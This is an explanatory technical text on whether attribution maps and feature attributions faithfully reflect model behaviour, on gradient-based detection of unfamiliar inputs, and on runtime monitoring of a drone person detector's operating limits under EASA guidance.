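Janiak and colleagues also tested whether the first head's score depended on the text. They wrote four prompts for which the score was high, including "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. This severely affected the scores of four other heads, but the first head's attributed support for "bottom" hardly changed, so that support did not come from the sentence about the cupboard.

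This second test measured the attribution, not the model's final answer, so it doesn't rule out a small constant push towards "bottom" that remains after the erasure. It also covered only one head in one small model. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers and adding interventions that let later components react.

### A sign that changes with the dictionary

Heads and layers often do several jobs at once, so researchers train dictionaries that split a layer's output $h$ into simpler features:

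$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ on the current text, $d_k$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary, and $b$ is a constant. The feature's direct logit attribution for word $w$ is $z_k\,(d_k \cdot u_w)$. Activations are normally zero or positive, so the sign of a nonzero attribution is normally the sign of $d_k \cdot u_w$.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that these directions fit poorly on unfamiliar text, because a layer's output then varies along different directions from those in the dictionary's training data. Their method rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it to about 2,000 unlabelled examples. It leaves the model and the activations $z_k$ unchanged.

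One example is a prompt for which GPT-2 Small predicts "American". Class specificity here is the average attribution for 20 nationality words minus the average for 10 unrelated words, summed over three features. By this measure, the features counted against nationalities with the original dictionary (−0.55) but in favour of them with the adapted one (+1.39).

A small rotation can change the sign of a feature's contribution if the feature's direction is nearly at right angles to the word direction. With $z = 2$ and a word direction of $(1, 0)$, a feature direction of $(-0.1, 1)$ gives a contribution of −0.2, and $(0.2, 1)$ gives +0.4.

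### Was the first sign wrong?

On HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to provoke false statements, replacing the layer's real output with the original dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's loss by 0.047. The adapted dictionary's reconstruction changed it by 0.001, which is some reason to trust that dictionary more. But a dictionary can reconstruct the whole output well and still give a particular feature the wrong direction.

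The positive sign is also more plausible, but that is not evidence that it is faithful. The comparison favours the adapted dictionary, because Lim and colleagues chose the three features by their causal effect on the target word under that dictionary. When they chose features with the original dictionary, on separate data, the average class specificity for nationalities on new prompts was positive with both dictionaries (1.31 and 1.39). Individual attributions kept their sign in 94% of cases, so the reversal for "American" is unusual.

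In ablation tests, removing the top features generally had a larger effect with the adapted dictionary. But the researchers ran these tests inside each dictionary's own reconstruction of the layer, so the results show how much each reconstruction depends on its features, not which dictionary describes the original model correctly.

A better test would keep the layer's real output and subtract the three features' vectors, $\sum_k z_k d_k$, before running the later layers. If the original dictionary's sign is right, this should make the nationality words more likely relative to the unrelated words, whereas subtracting the adapted dictionary's vectors should make them less likely. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model.

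Both predictions could come true, however, because the two runs subtract different vectors. The remaining question is which vector the model really adds when the features are active. To answer it, an investigator could compare closely matched prompts on which the features' activations differ by $\Delta z_k$, and measure the change in the layer's real output. Each dictionary predicts

$$\Delta h \approx \sum_k \Delta z_k\, d_k,$$

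and the measured $\Delta h$ doesn't depend on either dictionary. If it points towards nationality words on many such pairs, and other features barely change, the original sign was wrong. Without such a test, −0.55 and +1.39 show only that the sign depends on the dictionary.

Ablations can at least show whether a feature's effect is specific. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed name features from GPT-2 on the same name task. Removing a name's feature lowered the correct name's lead by 0.67 on average when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise.

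### Do attributions predict the effect of interventions?

For attention heads, direct attributions often agree with the effects of intervening on the heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave a Pythia model prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. They added up the direct attributions for 500 sets of heads in each of four conditions. The totals correlated at 0.84–0.92 with the effect of removing (ablating) the heads, and at 0.76–0.88 with the effect of replacing the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the other count. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also reports strong agreement between attribution and ablation for individual heads.

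Individual heads can have large errors even when the correlation is high. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between attributed and actual effects is bounded by an error term, which covers rescaling and the reactions of later components, but this term isn't guaranteed to be small. Direct attribution can also miss heads that work mainly through other heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that direct attribution failed to account for the known importance of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text.

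Agreement between attribution and ablation can also be partly circular. If an investigator selects heads because they add to the right answer's score, removing them will lower that score almost by definition. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) controls for this by also removing heads that add strongly to the answer's score but draw on parts of the text that don't contain the relevant fact. Removing those heads left the model's answers nearly as good as before, whereas removing the 50 top-ranked heads ruined them in most models.

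The ablation itself can be faulty. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of removing a head with a corrected one that acts before the layer's output projection. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, on data not used to choose them.

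Attributed influence is a poor guide to which features to edit when the aim is to change an answer in a particular way. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to make a model replace one US state capital with another. Editing groups of features that represented the relevant city, state or capital worked for 72.8% of pairs, while editing the features with the most attributed influence worked for 4.2%. The attributions can still be correct, because a feature can strongly affect an answer without representing the state the investigator wants to change.

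*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines mathematical solutions in which a model wrote a plus where it needed a minus, or the reverse. In all five models tested, direct attribution pointed to a few late layers or a band of late layers. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two of these layers pushed towards a minus even when the model correctly wrote a plus, and a layer between them pushed back. Unlike copy suppression, this looks like a fixed bias that another layer has to correct.

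The researchers then subtracted a single "sign" direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems, but in Phi-4 it reversed almost none. Phi-4 spread the decision over about 15 layers, and the sign it wrote typically led by 17.8 logits. An intervention that cut such a lead by 5 logits would confirm the direction of the attributed effect without changing the answer. The change in logits is therefore a better test of whether a contribution favors or opposes an answer than the number of answers that flip.

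## Clothing shown to a digit classifier: do maps reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A model trained only on handwritten digits will still return a digit for a photograph of a shirt, and an attribution method will still produce a map for it. In the same 2020 study that placed birds against skies and dogs in bamboo forests, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps look abnormal. They used four models to produce maps for 190 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One model was trained on clothing, one on handwritten digits, and one on birds and dogs. The fourth was the ImageNet classifier VGG-16.

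They compared the clothing model's map with the maps from the other three models for each picture and each of fifteen attribution methods. They used SSIM to measure visual similarity and rank correlation to compare the order of the pixels' scores, as in the randomisation tests.

### Similar outlines, unrelated rankings

The results for eight of the methods were:

| Method | Digit model: SSIM | Rank | Bird and dog model: SSIM | Rank | ImageNet model: SSIM | Rank |
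|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
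| PatternNet | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The maps often looked alike, but for the digit model the rank correlation was within 0.05 of zero for ten of the fifteen methods. Guided backpropagation and two variants of SmoothGrad were the clearest exceptions. The paper describes the visual similarity as particularly strong for the ImageNet model, but in its table that model has a lower SSIM than the digit model for twelve of the fifteen methods.

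With integrated gradients, for example, two maps can look alike and still rank the pixels differently. The researchers used a black baseline, so the black background of a clothing picture scores zero for every model. The garment's outline therefore appears even if the model has learned nothing about shirts, although the scores inside it may differ in size and sign. The blank background also raises SSIM. Guided backpropagation is an exception because it largely redraws the picture, and the two SmoothGrad variants are exceptions because they produce no negative scores, so their signs can't disagree.

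Someone looking at the digit model's map could therefore see a shirt, as they would expect from a good clothing classifier. They would need a second map, from a model trained on clothing, to notice the change in ranking. Even then, two clothing models trained from different random seeds might agree with each other no better than the digit and clothing models do.

The image and the predicted label are better clues than the map that an input is unfamiliar. In the user study, Adebayo and colleagues showed participants dogs whose breeds the classifier had never learned. Participants declined to recommend the classifier because its labels were wrong, not because of its maps. The researchers caution that this may not hold for tasks in which people have no expertise, where a wrong label is harder to spot.

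### Counting the gradients that are not zero

The clothing experiment compared different models on the same picture, but someone running a deployed system has one model and a stream of pictures, and wants to know which pictures are unfamiliar. In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) found a statistical sign of unfamiliar inputs in the gradients that methods such as Grad-CAM use to build their maps.

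GAIA runs a trained convolutional network on one picture and computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every position in its internal feature maps. It then gives each feature map $k$ in layer $l$ an abnormality score $e_{lk}$, which has two versions.

GAIA-Z uses what the researchers call zero-deflation. For familiar pictures, many gradients in the deeper layers are exactly zero, but for unfamiliar pictures far fewer are. The score is the share that are not zero,

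$$e_{lk} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\Big|\Big\{u : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{lk}_u} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|,$$

where $S_c$ is the score of the predicted class, $A^{lk}_u$ is the value at position $u$ and $Z$ is the number of positions.

GAIA-A uses the average gradient over a feature map, which is the weight that Grad-CAM gives to that map. For unfamiliar pictures, these averages include more extreme values. The method splits the network at its last feature map and computes

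$$e_{lk} = \frac{|\text{average inner gradient}|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}}.$$

The inner gradient measures how the last feature map responds to an earlier one. The output gradient measures how the sum of the log probabilities of all classes responds to the last feature map. Chen and colleagues divide one gradient by the other because the two move in opposite directions when a picture is unfamiliar.

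Both versions then combine the scores into a single number, $\sqrt{\sum_{l,k} e_{lk}^2}$, and flag the picture if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four positions each. If a familiar picture has one non-zero gradient in the first map and none in the second, its GAIA-Z scores are 0.25 and 0, which combine to 0.25. If an unfamiliar picture has three non-zero gradients in the first map and two in the second, its scores are 0.75 and 0.5, which combine to 0.90.

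### How often GAIA misses an unfamiliar picture

The usual error rate for such detectors is FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, and then counts the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass as well. The familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, or from ImageNet. The unfamiliar ones included house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, textures and, for ImageNet, plants and animals outside its classes. The average error rates were:

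| Familiar data and network | Best earlier method | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 37.1% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 74.5% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 66.1% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

The improvements on CIFAR are large. The paper's headline reductions of 23.10% and 45.41% are in percentage points. On ImageNet, two earlier methods did better than either version of GAIA, although Chen and colleagues point out that the better one needs careful tuning.

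Results also vary widely around the averages. With CIFAR-100 and WideResNet40, GAIA-Z missed 15% of the house numbers but 87% of the pictures from TinyImageNet, which, like CIFAR-100, shows everyday objects. The researchers describe GAIA as free of hyperparameters, but someone has to choose which layers it uses. On ImageNet they used only the last of four blocks, and including all four would have raised GAIA-A's error rate from 37.4% to 42.4%. They also acknowledge that GAIA works less well on vision transformers.

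If unfamiliar pictures are rare, an alarm from even a good detector is weak evidence that a picture is unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar. At the FPR95 threshold, about 495 familiar pictures would trigger an alarm. With GAIA-Z's best result, 97 unfamiliar pictures would also trigger one, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Splitting & Integrating*, argue that non-zero gradients don't distinguish unfamiliar pictures well, especially when random disturbances affect the familiar ones. Their method starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's output, and updates them layer by layer. It then integrates the gradients along a path from these examples to the real input. The criticism may be correct, but the revision barely changes the results. The reported error rates are 29.05% and 38.61%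 on CIFAR-100 and 37.31% on ImageNet, compared with GAIA's 29.10%, 38.63% and 37.42%. GAIA-A had already reached 36.29% on the second of these tests.

### Does the signal come from the gradients?

A detector that uses gradients may not need them. GradNorm, introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), measures how strongly the weights of a network's last layer would have to change to make its prediction more uniform. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022), Igoe, Chung and colleagues examined what goes into this number.

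Let $h_j$ be the features that enter the last layer, $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $C$ the number of classes. The gradient for the weight between feature $j$ and class $k$ is $h_j(p_k - 1/C)$. GradNorm adds up the absolute values, and the sum splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{j,k}\Big|h_j\Big(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\Big| = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \Big|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big|\Big)$$

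The left factor is the size of the network's internal features, and the right one is its confidence. An ordinary forward pass provides both, so the gradient adds no information.

On six pairings of small image collections, GradNorm had an average AUC of 0.906, while the confidence factor alone, which uses no gradients, had 0.935. On ImageNet, GradNorm had 0.864. Multiplying the size of the features by a different summary of the class scores gave 0.879, also without gradients.

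Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients show how much a network would have to relearn to handle a new picture. If this explained why these detectors work, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than gradients from the last layer. In a test designed to require real learning, the last layer's gradients did better, with an AUC of 0.925 compared with 0.787 for the whole network's.

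This work came before GAIA, which uses gradients with respect to features, not weights, but part of the criticism still applies to GAIA. In GAIA-A, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to the score of class $k$ is $1 - Cp_k$, which is $-C$ times the term $p_k - 1/C$ in GradNorm. So in a network that ends by averaging its feature maps and applying linear weights, the output gradient depends on the picture only through the predicted probabilities.

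The inner gradient doesn't reduce to the probabilities in this way. It had an error rate of 56.7% on ImageNet when used alone, compared with 67.0% for the output gradient alone and 37.4% for the two together. But gradients may still be unnecessary. The best gradient-free score that Igoe and colleagues found had an AUC of 0.917 on the same ImageNet benchmark, close to GAIA-A's 0.919. The gradient-free result is somewhat inflated, because Igoe and colleagues chose the score's settings on the test data.

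GAIA-Z may also have a simpler basis. In a ReLU network, a gradient is zero if every path from that position to the class score passes through an inactive unit. Counting inactive units directly would show whether the gradients add any information beyond that count. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) reports a different pattern, in which gradient directions are fairly consistent around a familiar input but conflict around an unfamiliar one.

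### A faithful map of a meaningless answer

Suppose a digit classifier scores the digit 1 by the amount of ink in the centre of the picture minus the amount at the sides, $f = c - s$. For a photograph of a narrow dress with $c = 8$ and $s = 3$, the score is 5 and the classifier outputs "1". With a black baseline, integrated gradients attributes 8 to the centre and −3 to the sides. Blacking out the centre lowers the score by 8, as the attribution implies.

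The map is faithful, but the answer is meaningless because a dress is not a digit. Detecting that the dress is unfamiliar would give us a good reason to discard the answer, but it wouldn't show that the map is wrong. A familiar input doesn't guarantee a faithful map either, since guided backpropagation can produce unfaithful maps even for ordinary photographs.

A detector can also fail on the dress. A handwritten 1 with the same amounts of ink gives the same score, and the gradients are 1 and −1 for every picture, so a detector that uses only the score and gradients can't separate the digit from the dress. The position paper *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* makes this objection to all detectors that rely on a classifier's features or uncertainty. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the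 other. Checks on physical operating conditions, such as the light level, avoid this problem because they don't use the classifier.

### Attribution quality on shifted pictures

Unfamiliar inputs could still make attributions less faithful. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) measured this for methods that explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions. The study used a classifier trained on a dataset of bird species and three kinds of shifted data: another bird dataset, pictures from 50 non-animal categories, and the original bird images with noise and distortions.

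The insertion score reveals the regions one by one, most important first, and averages the probability of the class along the way. Higher is better. The deletion score removes them in the same order, and lower is better. The best existing method in the study had these scores:

| Pictures | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar birds | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| Another bird collection | 0.523 | 0.017 |
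| Objects and scenes without animals | 0.311 | 0.026 |
| Distorted birds | 0.368 | 0.018 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the explanations degrade badly under shift. The insertion scores support this, but the deletion scores did not get worse. The insertion scores may have fallen partly because the classifier is less confident about shifted pictures. If its probability for the complete picture falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the insertion curve keeps the same shape, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.40, even though the explanation ranks the regions as well as before.

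Lower confidence alone would shrink both scores by about the same proportion. For the other bird collection, insertion fell by 28% and deletion by 37%, so lower confidence could account for most of the change. For the pictures without animals, insertion fell by 57% and deletion by only 6%, which is better evidence that the explanations got worse. Dividing each curve by the probability for the complete picture would make the comparison fairer, although partly hidden pictures are also unfamiliar inputs.

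The researchers' own method adds random noise to the model's weights and favours regions where the gradients stay stable. It raised the insertion score to 0.556 for the other birds, 0.349 for the pictures without animals and 0.380 for the distorted birds. All three were still far below the score for familiar birds. When the researchers adapted the method to object detection, insertion improved but deletion usually got worse.

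### Comparing attributions before and after deployment

A single attribution may look normal while the attributions for a whole population drift. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose comparing the distribution of attributions on held-out familiar data with that on new data. They compute Shapley values for both sets and train a simple classifier to predict which set a row of Shapley values came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the sets apart. If it can, its coefficients show which features changed.

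Consider a model that predicts delivery times in minutes, $f = 30 + 10r$, where $r$ is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not. It rained during 20% of the deliveries in the training data. The company then moves to a wetter city, where it rains during 60% of them. With the training average as the baseline, the score for rain is $10(r - 0.2)$:

| | Old city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries in the rain | 20% | 60% |
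| Score for rain on a wet delivery | +8 | +8 |
| Score for rain on a dry delivery | −2 | −2 |
| Average score for rain | 0 | +4 |

The model treats rain exactly as before, and the score for any given delivery is the same in both cities. Only the mix of deliveries has changed. A classifier that used these scores to separate new deliveries from old ones would have an AUC of

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8) = 0.70.$$

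Mougan and colleagues describe such a result as a change in the model's behaviour, which could mislead readers into thinking the model now works differently. Recomputing the baseline in the new city would cause more confusion, because the scores would become +4 and −6. Every delivery's score would fall by 4 although neither the delivery nor the model had changed.

Monitoring attributions does have advantages over monitoring inputs or predictions. If the delivery company also records the colour of its vans and the model ignores it, repainting the fleet changes the inputs but not the attributions. Shifts in the inputs can also cancel out in the predictions. In one of the paper's examples, the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the predictions keep the same distribution between 1 and 3, but the attributions for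 $x_1$ rise by 1 on average and those for $x_2$ fall by 1.

The researchers also tried the method on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who takes more than 20 minutes to get to work, then applied it to 2018 data. The attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

None of this shows whether the model has become less accurate. In the delivery example, the predictions may be just as good in the new city. But if roadworks make rain add 20 minutes instead of 10, the model will be wrong on every wet delivery, even though its inputs, predictions and attributions will look the same as before. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of change, known as concept shift, without the correct answers for new cases.

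Commercial monitoring tools from Amazon and Google nonetheless treat changing attributions as a possible sign of worse performance. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that nobody knows when that sign is reliable, and that attributions computed on shifted data may be unreliable too. The 2026 radiograph study supports their caution, since its maps shifted between hospitals but did not identify the wrong answers.

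Decker and colleagues instead attribute the estimated change in performance to individual features. Their method matches each new case to the most similar old cases, then restores some of its features to their old values and leaves the rest shifted. Shapley values divide the resulting change in estimated loss among the features. In the new city, none of the change would be attributed to rain if the estimated error were the same on wet and dry days. But estimating performance without correct answers requires assumptions about what has stayed the same, such as the effect of rain on delivery times. The company would have to time its deliveries to discover the roadworks.

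## A drone's person detector and the limits of its operating conditions

Engineers can write down the conditions in which a model is meant to work and check them with instruments, instead of relying on a statistical detector of unfamiliar inputs. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this with a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Before the drone lands, a neural network searches pictures from its downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe the system and its flight tests in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

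### Writing the conditions down

The researchers follow the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in separating the aircraft's operating conditions from those of the machine-learning component, which are called the component's operational design domain (ODD).

| Condition | Aircraft | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
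| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

The detector's limits come from the available training data and engineering judgement. A person's length in the picture is inversely proportional to the drone's height, so a person seen from 80 m appears a quarter as long as from 20 m and covers a sixteenth as many pixels. High speeds can blur the picture, and tilting the camera changes a person's apparent shape.

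The ODD has a lower altitude limit of 20 m, so it does not cover the last 20 m of a landing. The pilot or another system has to watch the pad then.

An aircraft needs these limits in a form that software can check. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a tool for this, which they tried on logs from the same project. An engineer draws the conditions as a tree, with branches for the environment, fixed objects and moving objects. Software exports the tree as a text file and turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. For altitude $h$, the triggers amount to

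$$h < 20 \quad\text{or}\quad h > 50.$$

These monitors are meant to run in flight, because watching the limits by hand would add to the pilot's workload. Someone still has to match each condition in the tree to a quantity in the aircraft's log, and a mistake would make the monitor check the wrong thing. A written ODD can also include conditions that no onboard sensor can measure. The paper's example is a cobbled road, which a sensor may not be able to tell from concrete.

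### What the drone checked in flight

During the test flights, one monitor compared altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the limits. It calculated the height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite-based altitude.

A second monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges of each picture. Entropy measures how varied the grey values are,

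$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. Software divides it by its maximum of 8, so a picture that is half black and half white scores 1/8. The edge value is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.

To compare all four properties with the training pictures at once, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance,

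$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ lists the picture's properties, $\mu$ lists their training averages and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose that two properties have a correlation of 0.9. A picture that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. If it is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. Checking each property separately would miss this.

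A safety switch treats the detector's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor reports a problem. The operator on the ground sees the camera picture overlaid with the detector's boxes and the monitors' results. When a picture fails a check, a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many pictures have failed in total and in the last 30 seconds. The detector processes up to 15 pictures a second, or 450 in 30 seconds, so the counter helps the operator distinguish a gust that briefly tilts the camera from a lasting problem.

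The pilot is the fallback and can always look at the picture and abort. This works when the drone is too high or too fast for the detector, but a dirty lens blurs the pilot's view too.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

In October 2022, the team flew the drone twelve times along the same route near Cochstedt, Germany, with mannequins in place of people on every flight except the first.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Within the three limits? |
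|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on the lens | Yes |

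The flights produced 6,993 pictures. The researchers labelled 587 of them by hand, chosen at random, and compared the labels with the detector's boxes. Precision is the share of boxes that were right, and recall is the share of mannequins that the detector found:

| Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled pictures | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The labelled pictures contained 684 objects, so a recall of 0.51 means that the detector missed about 335 of them. Its recall outside the ODD must have been lower, because the 0.51 includes the easier pictures within it. If half the mannequins were in pictures within the ODD, recall on the other half would have been 0.15.

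This is good evidence that the limits together separate easier pictures from harder ones. It doesn't show which limit matters most, because the researchers don't report results for each condition. They also filtered the pictures afterwards, so they measured what filtering can achieve rather than whether warnings led a pilot to make safer decisions. Some of the training pictures came from earlier test flights. If those flights used similar mannequins or the same airfield, the detector may do worse with real people elsewhere.

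Even within the ODD, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight. Some of these misses may have been harmless, because a box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, but it would still warn a pilot that someone is on the pad.

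### Inside the limits but unfamiliar

The twelfth flight shows how an input can be within the ODD's stated limits and still be out-of-distribution. The altitude, speed and camera angle were acceptable, but three layers of transparent tape blurred every picture. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape. These three measures depend only on how many pixels have each value, so shuffling the pixels would not change them.

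Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated the taped flight from the others perfectly. However, the test covered only one strong blur at one airfield, and it compared the taped flight with other test flights, not with the training pictures. A lightly smeared lens might give a value between those two. The monitor would probably also miss a person in an unfamiliar posture, because that person would barely change averages taken over the whole picture.

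Whether the taped flight was inside the operational design domain (ODD) depends on how completely the ODD specifies the operating conditions. If its limits included a minimum edge value, the same pictures would be outside it. EASA's definition allows for such a limit, since it covers each parameter's range and distribution, and dependencies between parameters.

Adding conditions makes it harder to collect data for every combination of them. EASA's guidance requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). If a developer divides six conditions, such as altitude, speed, pitch, roll, brightness and haze, into five ranges each, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, more than twice the number of pictures from all twelve flights.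 A training set can therefore include every altitude and every light level but no pictures from 50 m in haze.

The detector might also work outside the ODD. Suppose that the drone hovers at 55 m on a clear day above a person in a red jacket on grey concrete. The flight tests did not include that altitude, but the detector might well find the person, who would be only 9% shorter in the picture than at 50 m. The safety switch would still reject the detection because the altitude is outside the ODD.

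Rejecting it is reasonable if the drone can wait or land elsewhere, because a false alarm only delays the landing, while a missed person could be hit. But frequent rejections make the detector unavailable when the pilot needs it, so the developer has to weigh availability against the risk of missing a person when choosing the limits.

### What European guidance asks for

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is guidance that anticipates later rules. These objectives bear directly on an operator who sees an explanation or a warning:

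| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task |
| EXP-18 | Provide training and instructions for handling possible results of ODD and confidence monitoring |
| EXP-19 | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions, so that they can take corrective action in time |

The concept paper states EXP-17 in a single sentence and suggests no way of meeting it, though it suggests ways of meeting several neighbouring objectives. The paper lists attribution maps among the possible ways to explain an output. A developer who chose them would need evidence that they are faithful, such as results from intervention and randomisation tests.

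Monitoring the ODD is a separate duty. Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to check whether its inputs are within the ODD, and under EXP-07 it should be able to do a similar check on the confidence of its outputs. According to the concept paper, the results may contribute to an explanation but don't replace one. For example, the system could warn that the drone is at 60 m without explaining why the detector drew a box. Even a faithful map of the box wouldn't show that the drone is too high.

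The warning light addresses EXP-19. EXP-18 also requires a procedure, such as stopping the descent if the light stays on for three seconds. Without one, the pilot has to decide during the approach what the light means for the landing.

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers the same two levels of AI as the 2024 paper. This proposal provides the general framework, and a second will apply it to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list drone manufacturers among those affected.

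On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March, but that the agency had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. The objectives in the table were therefore still guidance then, and the final rules may word them differently.

The agency also proposed a third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and the consultation ran until 12 August. This issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The drone's present fallback is unavailable if nobody is watching the camera picture.

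### An odd map during an approach: an invented example

Suppose that the drone is descending at 2 m/s when the detector draws a box around a figure at the edge of the pad. The attribution map for the box's score puts most of the weight on a painted line beside the figure and little on the figure itself. Afterwards, an engineer finds this record for the picture:

| Logged condition | Value | Reference |
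|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 34 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 4 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera pitch | −14° | −10° to +10° |
| Camera roll | 2° | −10° to +10° |
| Position | Inside the permitted zone | Permitted zone |
| Edge value | 0.15 | At least 0.1 on flights without tape |

The engineer should check altitude, speed, camera angle and position before the picture's own properties, because these readings don't depend on the picture, the detector or the map. Here the pitch is outside the ODD. That is reason enough not to rely on the detector, but it doesn't prove that the tilt caused the odd map. Pictures from a second or two earlier may show nearly the same scene with the camera level. If the highlight is on the figure in those pictures, the tilt is a likely cause. If it is still on the line, the engineer has to look further.

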